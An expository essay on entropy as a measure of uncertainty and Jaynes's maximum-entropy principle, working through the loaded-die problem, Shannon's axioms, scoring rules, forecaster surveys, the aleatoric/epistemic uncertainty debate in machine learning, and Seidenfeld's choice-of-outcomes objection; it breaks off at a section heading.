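# Entropy as a measure of uncertainty and the maximum-entropy principle in forecasting and statistical inference

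## Forecasting from partial information: a loaded die

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable. Under the principle of maximum entropy, people who know something about an uncertain quantity, but not enough to work out its probabilities, should adopt the highest-entropy probabilities that fit what they know. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes stated the principle in 1957. Physicists, statisticians and economists have used it since, and critics have disputed it in print since at least 1970.

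*The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes Jaynes's standard illustration, from his 1962 lectures at the Brandeis Summer School. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to give a probability to each face on the next throw, without knowing the individual results or what is wrong with the die.

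A distribution is an assignment of probabilities, adding up to 1, to all the possible outcomes. For the die it consists of six numbers, p₁ to p₆. What Jaynes wanted was a predictive distribution, meaning a distribution over what an observer will see next. This is a fuller forecast than a single number such as 4.5, because anyone who has it can work out fair odds for any bet on the next throw. The expected value, or mean, of a distribution is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

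1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅ + 6·p₆

The expected value of a fair die roll is 3.5, which is not a possible outcome.

A constraint is a condition that the distribution must satisfy. Jaynes read the report about the die as the constraint that the expected value equals 4.5. Not all information can serve as a constraint. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, required the information to be "testable", meaning that there is a procedure for determining whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. A stated mean is testable. His example of information that is not testable is a report that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. The report could well be relevant if Jones is shrewd, but nobody knows how to turn it into a constraint.

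A mean of 4.5 does not determine the die's six probabilities, which have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the mean. For example, the mean is 4.5 if 4 and 5 each have probability 0.5, and also if 1 has probability 0.3 and 6 has probability 0.7. Any mixture of these two distributions also has a mean of 4.5, so infinitely many distributions fit.

### Entropy and the answer for the die

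Entropy gives a way of ranking the candidates. For a distribution p over the six faces it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆)

where a face with probability zero contributes nothing. Take the distribution with half on 4 and half on 5. Each of those two faces contributes −½ log ½. With natural logarithms that is ½ × 0.693, or about 0.347, so the entropy is 0.693 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2 each face contributes exactly ½ and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for one toss of a fair coin. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

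The table gives the entropy of a fair die and of five distributions that all have mean 4.5.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die (mean 3.5) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.792 |
| Only 1 and 6 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| Half on 4, half on 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A quarter each on 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
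| Probabilities rising in a straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |

The last row is Jaynes's answer, which has an entropy of 1.614 nats, the highest of any distribution with mean 4.5. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) gives the same six probabilities and the same entropy, and an online course page, *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, reproduces the probabilities with a short numerical search. Every face has some probability, and each is about 1.45 times as probable as the face one spot lower. Jaynes printed the answer to five digits. Van Enk gives only three to avoid a misleading impression of precision, which seems right for a forecast based on a single number.

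Jaynes also limited the answer to the next throw. He said that it was not a claim about frequencies, and he could not use it to find the probability of, say, two sixes in a row.

A second quantity, relative entropy, measures how far a distribution p departs from a distribution q:

D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + p₆ log(p₆/q₆)

Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If p is the half-and-half distribution on 4 and 5, and q is the fair die, each of the two faces contributes ½ log 3, for a total of log 3, or 1.099 nats. Swapping p and q changes the result to infinity, because the fair die can show faces that have zero probability under the half-and-half distribution.

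When q is the fair die, D(p‖q) equals 1.792 minus the entropy of p. The distribution with the highest entropy is therefore also the one that departs least from equal probabilities, and for the loaded die the departure is 0.178 nats. Minimizing D(p‖q) is the more general rule, since a forecaster may have reasons to start from a reference distribution that isn't uniform. Polson and Zantedeschi use "maximum entropy" when the reference distribution is uniform and "minimum relative entropy" otherwise.

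### From Laplace to Jaynes

The oldest part of the principle is the rule of equal probabilities. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that we are equally uncertain about each case. If we know nothing about a die, this gives each face a probability of one-sixth. Laplace's rule no longer applies once someone reports an average of 4.5, because we are no longer equally uncertain about each face. Maximum entropy applies in both situations. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so Laplace's answer is a special case.

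The mathematics came from physics. Nobody can record the position and momentum of every particle in a gas, but an experimenter can measure a few bulk quantities such as its energy. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann treated all the arrangements of the particles that have the measured energy as equally probable. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, describes this as a sound starting point that is very awkward to calculate with, and explains that the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs avoided the difficulty by fixing only the expected value of the energy and then taking the distribution with the highest entropy. In that distribution, the probability of each arrangement changes exponentially with its energy. Boltzmann's approach yields the same form for a small part of a large system, so physicists were justified in using Gibbs's easier mathematics. Jaynes's die is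 a simple version of Gibbs's gas, in which the faces correspond to the arrangements and the number of spots to the energy.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, arrived at the same formula in 1948 while studying communication. He derived it from a few conditions that a measure of uncertainty ought to meet. Holmes writes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across this work in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, and later ranked it as the most important by any scientist since the Dirac equation. Shannon was more cautious, and in 1956 he published a short piece, "The Bandwagon", urging moderation in the use of information theory in other fields.

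A year later, Jaynes took the opposite view. He argued that Gibbs's entropy and Shannon's were the same concept as well as the same formula, and that Gibbs's method was therefore a form of inference. On this view, physics supplies the possible states and their properties, and the rest is how anyone should reason from incomplete information on any subject. He concluded that the results are the best estimates the information allows, whether or not experiment agrees with them.

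Shalizi accepts the method in physics but thinks extending it to all inference is a mistake, mainly because physicists and statisticians have different information. A physicist has a few bulk measurements and no access to individual molecules, whereas a statistician usually has every observation and has no need to discard everything but the average. The method suits the die problem well because the person who threw the die has withheld the counts for each face. Given those counts from a very large number of throws, a forecaster would use the observed frequencies.

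### What "maximally noncommittal" means

Jaynes called the maximum-entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal" about everything except the information given, and also wrote that it "assumes the least". Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, restates the idea more exactly, saying that the distribution is noncommittal about those propositions that the evidence leaves undetermined. For a die that averages 4.5, someone who puts half the probability on 4 and half on 5 is claiming that the next throw cannot be a six, which the average does not support. Spreading the probability evenly over 3 to 6 likewise implies that the die never shows 1 or 2. The maximum-entropy distribution gives every face some probability.

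In 1968 Jaynes applied maximum entropy to a less artificial problem, from crystal physics. An impurity atom may sit at any of n sites in a crystal, and we want the probability that a neutron fired at the crystal will bounce off it. X-ray experiments show that the atom is moderately more likely to occupy some sites than others, which Jaynes expressed as an average of 0.3 for a certain cosine that runs from −1 to 1 across the sites. If all sites were equally probable, the answer would be 0.50. Maximum entropy with the X-ray result gives 0.48. Had the average been 0.95, the answer would have dropped to 0.09. Stronger evidence moves the forecast further from the equal-probability value, as one would hope.

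A noncommittal distribution can still be lopsided. Given only the loaded die's average, the maximum-entropy principle assigns more than six times as much probability to 6 as to 1. The resulting forecast is also not necessarily reliable. Jaynes held that the principle yields reliable predictions only of quantities for which the distribution has a sharp peak. In statistical mechanics, there are so many possible states that the relative width of the peak is typically about one part in a million million. The die has only six states, and its most probable face has about one chance in three.

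The phrase rested on a principle that Jaynes thought no one could dispute, that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He was arguing against the "personalistic" school of the American statistician Leonard Savage, which allowed reasonable people to assign different ones. Maximum entropy satisfies the principle for the die, because exactly one distribution that fits the information has the highest entropy. But it does so only for people who already agree on how to describe the problem.

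### What a user has to settle

The list of outcomes is part of that description, and the six faces seem the obvious choice. Van Enk reports the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's observation that the probabilities for the number of spots change if the forecaster also records which side faces of the die are visible after the throw and applies the rule to that longer list, even though the extra detail looks irrelevant.

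Turning the reported 4.5 into a constraint requires an interpretation, because 4.5 is an average of past throws and the constraint is a condition on the probabilities for a future one. Jaynes introduced his solution with the words "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint", and much of the later controversy is about whether to interpret the data that way. Van Enk agrees with the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jos Uffink that there is no particular reason to do so, and that a follower of Bayes's rule would more naturally treat the reported average as data.

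Someone who accepts the six faces and the constraint still needs a reason to choose the distribution with the highest entropy. The straight-line distribution in the table also has a mean of 4.5 and leaves every face possible, and its entropy is only 0.018 nats lower. But it gives a throw of 1 a probability of 0.024, compared with 0.054 under maximum entropy, a difference that would matter to a bettor. Defenders of the principle have based their arguments on the number of sequences of throws that fit the average, the worst penalty a forecaster could suffer, and consistency requirements on reasoning in general.

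The remaining difficulty is how to update the forecast on new information. Suppose the next throw is hidden and an honest observer reports that the number is even. Bayes's rule keeps the old probabilities for 2, 4 and 6 in proportion and scales them up to add to 1, which gives a six a probability of 0.587. Maximising entropy afresh over the three even faces, with the mean still held at 4.5, gives it 0.466. The choice between the two depends on whether the average of 4.5 should still constrain the forecast after the observer's report.

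## Measuring how uncertain a forecast is

Entropy is average surprise. If a forecaster gave an outcome probability p, the surprise when it happens is −log p. This is zero if the forecaster was certain of the outcome, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. An outcome with probability ½ carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability ¼ carries 2. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add. Two heads in a row from a fair coin have probability ¼ and carry 2 bits of surprise, 1 for each head.

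Under the maximum-entropy forecast for the loaded die, a six has probability 0.347 and a surprise of 1.53 bits, while a one has probability 0.054 and a surprise of about 4.2 bits. Multiplying each face's surprise by its probability and adding the results gives an entropy of 2.33 bits, or 1.614 nats.

### Shannon's three conditions

Shannon wanted a function H that would measure, given the probabilities of the possible outcomes, how uncertain we are of which one will occur. He required H to change continuously with the probabilities and, when all outcomes are equally probable, to increase with the number of outcomes. He also required that if we break a choice into two successive choices, the original H must equal the H of the first choice plus the H of the second, weighted by the probability of facing each version of the second choice.

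Grouping requires the total uncertainty to be the same whether someone learns an outcome in one step or in several. For a fair die, learning the face in one step resolves log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. Learning first whether the face is odd or even resolves 1 bit, and then learning which of the three remaining faces it is resolves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which again gives a total of 2.585 bits.

Shannon proved that the only functions meeting all three conditions have the form −K Σ p log p, where the positive constant K sets the unit. The proof relies mainly on the grouping condition. A choice among 36 equally probable outcomes is a choice among 6 followed by another choice among 6, so H for 36 must be twice H for 6, and the only increasing function that always behaves like this is the logarithm. The formula for unequal probabilities follows from grouping equally probable outcomes. Suppose a fair die has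 three red faces, two blue and one green, so that the colours have probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Learning the face takes 2.585 bits in all. Once we know the colour, finding the face takes 1.585 bits half the time, 1 bit a third of the time and nothing otherwise, or 1.126 bits on average. That leaves 1.459 bits for the colour, which is what the entropy formula gives. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

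The theorem assumes that a measure of uncertainty should satisfy the grouping condition. One minus the sum of the squared probabilities is smooth and grows with the number of equally probable outcomes, but it gives 0.833 for the die in one step and 0.5 + 0.667 = 1.167 in two, so anyone who prefers it has to reject that condition. The theorem doesn't imply that one should choose the distribution with the largest H. Jaynes added that rule. Shannon wrote that his theory did not need the theorem, which served mainly to make his definitions plausible, and that their real justification would lie in their implications.

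### Entropy and variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a more familiar measure of spread than entropy. The two measures can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders.

| Distribution over the faces | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Half on 3, half on 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Half on 1, half on 6 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Fair die | 2.92 | 2.585 |
| Maximum entropy with mean 4.5 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

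A die that shows only 1 or 6, with equal probability, has more than twice the variance of a fair die but well under half its entropy. The variance is high because both faces are far from the mean, so even the best single-number forecast, 3.5, always misses by 2.5. The entropy is low because one yes-or-no question is enough to find out which face came up, whereas a fair die takes more than two and a half questions on average.

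Entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes but not on their numerical values. This makes it the natural measure when outcomes have no numerical order, such as which of four candidates will win an election or what caused a fire, because such outcomes have no mean and so no variance. When the outcomes do have a numerical order, that insensitivity to values is a drawback. A forecast split evenly between 2% and 3% inflation has 1 bit of entropy, and so does one split evenly between 2% and 12%, but a central bank would want to tell them apart. Entropy also depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the outcomes.

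Decision theory gives a rule for choosing a measure of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the loss that a person holding them expects from their best decision. If the decision is to name one number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the decision is to state a whole distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the best choice is to state one's actual beliefs and the expected loss is the entropy. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, finds the same correspondence between losses and measures of uncertainty in the philosophy of belief, and adds that equal probabilities are the most uncertain state only for someone who regards errors in every direction as equally bad.

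### Scoring a forecast

The loss that leads to entropy is the logarithmic score. A forecaster who states the distribution q and then sees outcome x pays a penalty of −log q(x). Suppose the outcomes really follow a distribution p. The average penalty is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The middle step adds and subtracts Σ p log p. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the relative entropy of p from q, which is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes p therefore expects a lower penalty from reporting p than from any other report. Statisticians call a penalty with this property strictly proper. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) sets out the general result that, under every strictly proper penalty, the average penalty is an entropy of some kind plus a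 measure of distance between forecast and truth. With squared error, the two parts are the variance and the squared error in the mean.

Suppose a forecaster uses the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 4.5 for a die that is actually fair. The average penalty is 2.863 bits, of which 2.585 bits come from the entropy of the die and 0.278 bits from the error in the forecast. Based on their own probabilities, the forecaster expected an average penalty of only 2.33 bits.

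The gap can be far wider. A forecast that gives a six probability 0.95 and each other face 0.01 has an entropy of 0.40 bits. If the die is fair, the forecast's average penalty is 5.55 bits, more than twice the penalty for a forecast that gives every face equal probability. Low entropy means that a forecast is confident, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with outcomes. Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly warn that a machine-learning model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model.

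### Entropy in surveys of forecasters

Economists can measure the uncertainty of published forecasts such as those in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks participants to spread probability over a grid of ranges, or bins, for quantities such as inflation. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) reports that participants use nearly six bins on average and that their mean normalized entropy is about 0.5. Normalized entropy is usually the entropy divided by its maximum for the number of bins, so it is 0 when all the probability is in one bin and 1 when it is spread evenly over all of them. On a grid of sixteen bins, 0.5 would mean 2 bits, the entropy of an even spread over four bins. A participant who uses six of the sixteen bins and scores 0.5 must therefore give some of them very little probability.

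An analyst can compute the entropy of a forecast's bins from the reported probabilities alone. To compute a variance, the analyst also has to assume where in each bin the probability sits, and the outermost bins may have no outer edge.

Entropy cannot show whether forecasters are as uncertain as they should be. *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?* (Clark, Ganics and Mertens, 2022) discusses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. It cites Clements and Galvão (2017), who compared the spread of the survey's probability distributions with the actual errors of its single-number forecasts and found that the distributions overstated the uncertainty. It also cites evidence that individual respondents' distributions often disagree with their own single-number forecasts, and that respondents round their probabilities.

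Measured uncertainty also depends on how an analyst combines the respondents' forecasts. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* computes each statistic for each forecaster and then averages, whereas Clark and colleagues use the average distribution across respondents. Suppose one economist is certain inflation will be between 1% and 2%, and another is certain it will be between 2% and 3%. Each forecast has zero entropy, so the average entropy is zero, but the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy of an average distribution equals the average entropy of the individual distributions plus a measure of their disagreement, which is their average relative entropy from the average distribution.

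### Two coins with the same entropy

The same arithmetic applies to a single forecaster who is considering more than one possibility. For example, a forecaster may know that one coin is fair and that another is biased, landing heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9. Having no idea which, the forecaster gives each possibility probability ½. The forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is then ½ for both coins, so both forecasts have an entropy of 1 bit.

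Yet the forecaster's position is quite different in the two cases. If someone revealed the direction of the bias, the entropy of the next toss would fall to

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

This is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance. The remaining 0.531 bits is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part due to ignorance. It is the average relative entropy of the two possible coins with respect to the 50:50 forecast, also called the mutual information between the toss and the coin. For the fair coin, the entire 1 bit is due to chance.

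Entropy distinguishes the two coins if the forecast covers more than the next toss. After one toss of the fair coin, the entropy of the next is still 1 bit. If the biased coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises to 0.9, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.82, and the entropy of that toss drops to 0.68 bits. A forecast of two tosses therefore has an entropy of 2 bits for the fair coin and 1.68 bits for the biased one.

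The identity behind the split is an old result in information theory. It is popular now because of machine learning, where researchers commonly train several models on the same task and average their predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits the modern version to Depeweg and colleagues (2018) and to Smith and Gal (2018). Researchers use the ignorance term to choose which examples to label next, to decide when a model should decline to answer, and to spot inputs unlike the model's training data.

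### The dispute over the split

The two numbers add up to the total, but researchers disagree about whether they measure chance and ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) makes the main case that they don't, using various beliefs about the probability that a coin lands heads. The table compares two of its cases with the fair coin and the biased coin. All four beliefs lead to a 50:50 forecast. The last two columns split the variance of the toss instead, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

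| Belief about the probability of heads | Chance (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Chance (variance) | Ignorance (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Someone who thinks every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely seems to know less about the coin than anyone else in the table. But their ignorance term is 0.28 bits, about half the figure for the biased coin. The term is largest for someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict among the possible coins, not lack of knowledge. They accept that the number is meaningful. One toss of a coin with two heads or two tails reveals which it is, so the toss gives a full bit of information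 about the coin.

Their claim that the ignorance term can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around an unchanged average also looks mistaken. When the average is unchanged, so is the total entropy. The entropy of a coin is a concave function of its bias, so spreading the belief lowers the average entropy of the possible coins, and the ignorance term must rise. Their example compares two beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not support the claim. They also want a measure that rises with every such spread and is largest for the uniform belief. No measure can do both, because the belief that the bias is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, has the same average as the uniform belief and is more spread out.

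*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats these criticisms and adopts the variance split as free from them. The coin examples suggest that it is only partly free. The variance version gives the same ignorance, 0.013, to a uniform belief over 0.3 to 0.7 and one over 0.45 to 0.85, while the entropy version gives slightly different values, 0.039 and 0.043 bits. But the variance version also ranks the uniform belief over 0 to 1 below the biased coin. It also isn't clear that ignorance should stay the same when a belief shifts without changing shape. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 adds about thirteen times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 0.50 when it is 0.54, so a forecaster scored this way has reason to care where the belief lies.

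*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) offers a different replacement, the average relative entropy between pairs of possible coins. For the biased coin this is 1.27 bits, which brings the total for a single toss to 1.74 bits, above the 1-bit maximum entropy of a forecast with two outcomes. The total can be read as the expected penalty of a forecaster who picks one of the possible coins at random and bets as if it were the real one, though few people would forecast that way if they could average the possibilities instead.

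The chance term also has problems, because it is an average over whatever the forecaster considers possible. A forecaster with the uniform belief reports 0.72 bits of chance, but if the coin lands heads 99% of the time, the true figure is 0.08 bits, and only a long run of tosses will reveal it. Wimmer and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available pictures. In three of four cases, the estimated chance term started high and fell as the data grew, although the amount of noise in the pictures had not changed. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 conference blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

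Bickford Smith and colleagues explain such failures by treating both terms as estimates. One estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the other, the ignorance term, estimates how much entropy would fall by then. In simulations simple enough to solve exactly, the ignorance term could be far from the eventual fall when data were scarce. It was closer to the information that one more observation would give about the model's parameters. The researchers suggest that this is why the term still works well for choosing which examples to label next, a task that looks only a short way ahead.

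*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the entropy-based measure of ignorance is incompatible with the usual definition of ignorance as the part of uncertainty that more data can remove. Suppose the forecaster wants to predict the biased coin but may toss only the fair one. The ignorance term for the biased coin stays at 0.531 bits however many tosses they make. If they may toss the biased coin itself, Young's bound puts the term below 0.01 nats after ten tosses. Whether data can remove the ignorance depends on which data the forecaster can get, so Young proposes a separate category for ignorance that only a different source of data can remove. Young also shows that disagreement among separately trained models, the usual practical estimate of ignorance, can shrink to zero while the true term stays positive.

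Researchers disagree about whether to keep the two-way division. Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop it and ask how much a specified set of new data should reduce the uncertainty that matters for a specified decision. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms for loose communication but have researchers say exactly what they mean by them. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) hold that the distinction is sound and that the faults lie in particular mathematical versions of it. Alamri and colleagues themselves derive the measures from the choice of penalty, so that the logarithmic score gives the entropy split and squared error gives the variance split. This seems the most useful way to read the numbers in the table. Whatever name it is given, the 0.531 bits is the amount by which learning the direction of the bias would reduce a forecaster's expected logarithmic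 penalty on the next toss.

The maximum-entropy forecast for Jaynes's loaded die is a single distribution, with no set of possible dice behind it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) counts all the entropy of such a forecast as chance and none as ignorance. That cannot be right here, because the forecaster knows only the die's average and would revise the forecast on seeing the counts for each face. Dividing the forecast's 2.33 bits of entropy between chance and ignorance would first require assigning probabilities to the different ways the die could be loaded.

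## Choosing the list of outcomes and the reference distribution

An example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld shows how much the forecast for a die can change when the forecaster replaces the six faces with a longer list of outcomes.

### Seidenfeld's fourteen cases

In the example, which Seidenfeld published in 1986, an observer records the top face of a die and whether the one or two visible side faces add up to more than the top face, the same, or less. Six faces and three comparisons would make eighteen cases, but four cannot happen, which leaves fourteen. When 1 is on top, every side face shows at least 2, so the sides always add up to more. When 2 or 4 is on top, the visible sides never add up to exactly that number.

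Suppose that someone reports an average of 55/14, or about 3.93 spots. The table shows the maximum-entropy probabilities of the faces on each list.

| Top face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Six-outcome list | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| Fourteen-case list | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

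With the same die and the same report, a bookmaker using the six-outcome list would think 8 to 1 fair odds against a 1, while one using the fourteen-case list would offer 13 to 1.

The difference comes from Shannon's grouping condition. The entropy of the fourteen-case list includes the average uncertainty left once the face is known, so maximising it shifts probability towards faces with more cases. That remaining uncertainty is at most log 3, or 1.10 nats, for a face with three cases and 0.69 nats for a face with two, and it is zero for face 1, which has only one case. On the six-outcome list, each face's probability is a fixed multiple of the one before. On the fourteen-case list, this sequence is also weighted by the number of cases for each face. With an average of 55/14, the fixed multiple is 1, so each face's probability is its number of cases divided by fourteen.

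### Whether the two lists express the same knowledge

The mathematician Jeff Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, replies that the two lists represent different knowledge. He discusses the version with no reported average, in which a 1 has probability 1/6 on the six-outcome list and 1/14 on the fourteen-case list. The fourteen-case list alone contains only the information that exactly one of fourteen things will happen. Paris imagines a solid with fourteen numbered faces, for which 1/14 each is plainly the sensible answer. A critic could sort the faces into six groups, treat the groups as equally probable, and get 1/6 for a group containing a single face. That would be as silly as giving 1/14 for a face of an ordinary die, because in both cases the critic leaves out a fact about the object and then uses that fact to ridicule the answer.

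Paris adds that anyone who thinks the side faces matter should treat all numberings of the die alike. The fourteen cases depend on which numbers are on which faces. If the observer makes the same comparison under every permutation of the six numbers, the probability of a 1 returns to 1/6. The same step should work for a die with a reported average, because every face then has equally many cases, and an equal bonus for every face does not move the maximum.

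This defends the arithmetic of maximum entropy, but it moves the difficulty to the earlier step of stating what is known. Paris's rule is that the forecaster must include everything known. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, gives a related reading, in which anyone who uses the principle assumes that the informant left out nothing relevant. Paris concedes that nobody can write down all they know, and that he has only a "gut feeling" that facts about his dog are irrelevant to the throw. He calls this a serious objection to everyday use, and advises re-examining the stated knowledge whenever the probabilities offend common sense. That works for a die, where everyone can see that 1/14 is wrong, but it helps less with a forecast for which nobody has a strong expectation.

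### What the symmetry of the die settles

A more direct reply is that the die itself gives a reason to use the six-outcome list. Paris describes the symmetry that maximum entropy respects. If relabelling the outcomes does not change the statement of what someone knows, the outcomes that trade places must have equal probabilities. Suppose someone knows only that the probability of two propositions both being true is 1/3. Swapping the other three combinations of true and false does not change that statement, so each has probability 2/9.

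For a cube, the relabellings are rotations. Any face can rotate to the top, but rotations do not turn the fourteen cases into one another. When 6 is on top and two side faces are visible, for example, there are four possible pairs of side faces. Two of the pairs add up to more than 6, one to exactly 6 and one to less. Giving these three cases equal probabilities would favour some views of the die over others for no reason. An observer who wants a longer list can use all twenty-four combinations of a top face and a visible pair. Each top face appears in four of them, so this list gives the same answer as the six-outcome list.

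Equal starting probabilities can be defended even though a loaded die is not symmetrical, because the symmetry is in what the forecaster knew before learning the average, when they had no idea which way the die was loaded. This seems right for someone who knows nothing else about dice. But a die with hollowed-out spots is slightly lighter on the six side, and a forecaster who knows this has a reason to start from unequal probabilities.

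Many problems have no symmetry that can guide the choice of outcomes as rotation does for the cube. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, recall a puzzle about a book of unknown colour. If the possibilities are "coloured" and "not coloured", and each is equally probable, the probability that the book is coloured is 1/2. If the equally probable possibilities are seven colours plus black and white, it is 7/9.

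### Fixing the reference distribution first

Relative entropy removes the dependence on the list, provided that the forecaster settles the reference distribution beforehand and keeps to it. Splitting each face into cases splits the relative entropy as well:

D(cases) = D(faces) + p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + p₆D₆

Here D₁ measures how far the division of face 1 into its cases departs from the division in the reference distribution, and D₂ to D₆ do the same for the other faces. A report about the average number of spots does not constrain these divisions, so the forecaster can make D₁ to D₆ all zero by keeping the reference proportions within each face. The forecaster then only has to minimise D(faces), which is the original problem with six outcomes. Seidenfeld proved this as a lemma, and it holds for any refinement as long as the constraints concern only the original outcomes.

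Suppose the reference distribution gives each face a probability of 1/6. On the fourteen-case list, the single case for face 1 then has a reference probability of 1/6, and the reference probabilities of the three cases for face 3 add up to 1/6, in any proportions. With the average fixed at 55/14, the forecaster again obtains probabilities of 0.111 for a 1 and 0.234 for a 6.

Assigning equal probability to all fourteen cases also gives a reference distribution for the faces, with 1/14 on a 1 and 3/14 on a 3. The two bookmakers therefore start from different reference distributions, and the lemma does not determine which one to use. It does make the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. It also qualifies Jaynes's phrase "maximally noncommittal", since the answer is noncommittal only relative to the chosen reference distribution. A forecaster revises this same distribution when a new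 constraint arrives.

### Quantities on a continuous scale

The difficulty is worse for a quantity that can take any value in a range, because there is no obvious list of outcomes. The side x of a cubic box, for example, might be anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. A probability density, p(x), gives the probability per unit of length, and the usual analogue of entropy replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ p log p dx. With no constraint except the limits, this integral is largest when the density is uniform, so the probability that the side is below 0.5 metres is 0.5.

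Someone else measures the box by its volume, x³, which also lies between 0 and 1. Maximising entropy in the volume makes the volume uniform. A side below 0.5 metres means a volume below 0.125 cubic metres, so the same event now has probability 0.125. As with the die, the disagreement is about how to divide the possibilities into cases. Dividing the possible volumes into eight equal intervals puts every side up to 0.5 metres into the first interval, whereas dividing the possible sides into eight equal intervals spreads those same boxes over four.

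Jaynes argued that the integral is the wrong formula. Shannon's theorem covers only discrete outcomes, and nobody had derived the continuous version from it. Jaynes started from a discrete set of points and let them crowd together, which led to a different expression:

−∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

The function m(x) is proportional to the limiting density of the points. Apart from the sign and a constant, the corrected entropy is the relative entropy of p from m. When the forecaster switches from side to volume, p and m change by the same factor, so their ratio and the answer stay the same. If m is uniform in the side, its density in the volume v is (1/3)v^(−2/3), and maximising the corrected entropy in the volume gives 0.5 again.

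With no constraint beyond the limits, the maximum-entropy distribution is m. Jaynes accepted that m must therefore describe complete ignorance of x, that the conclusions depend on it, and that maximum entropy cannot supply it. He called this the shortcoming of the principle until then.

### Using symmetry to find the reference measure

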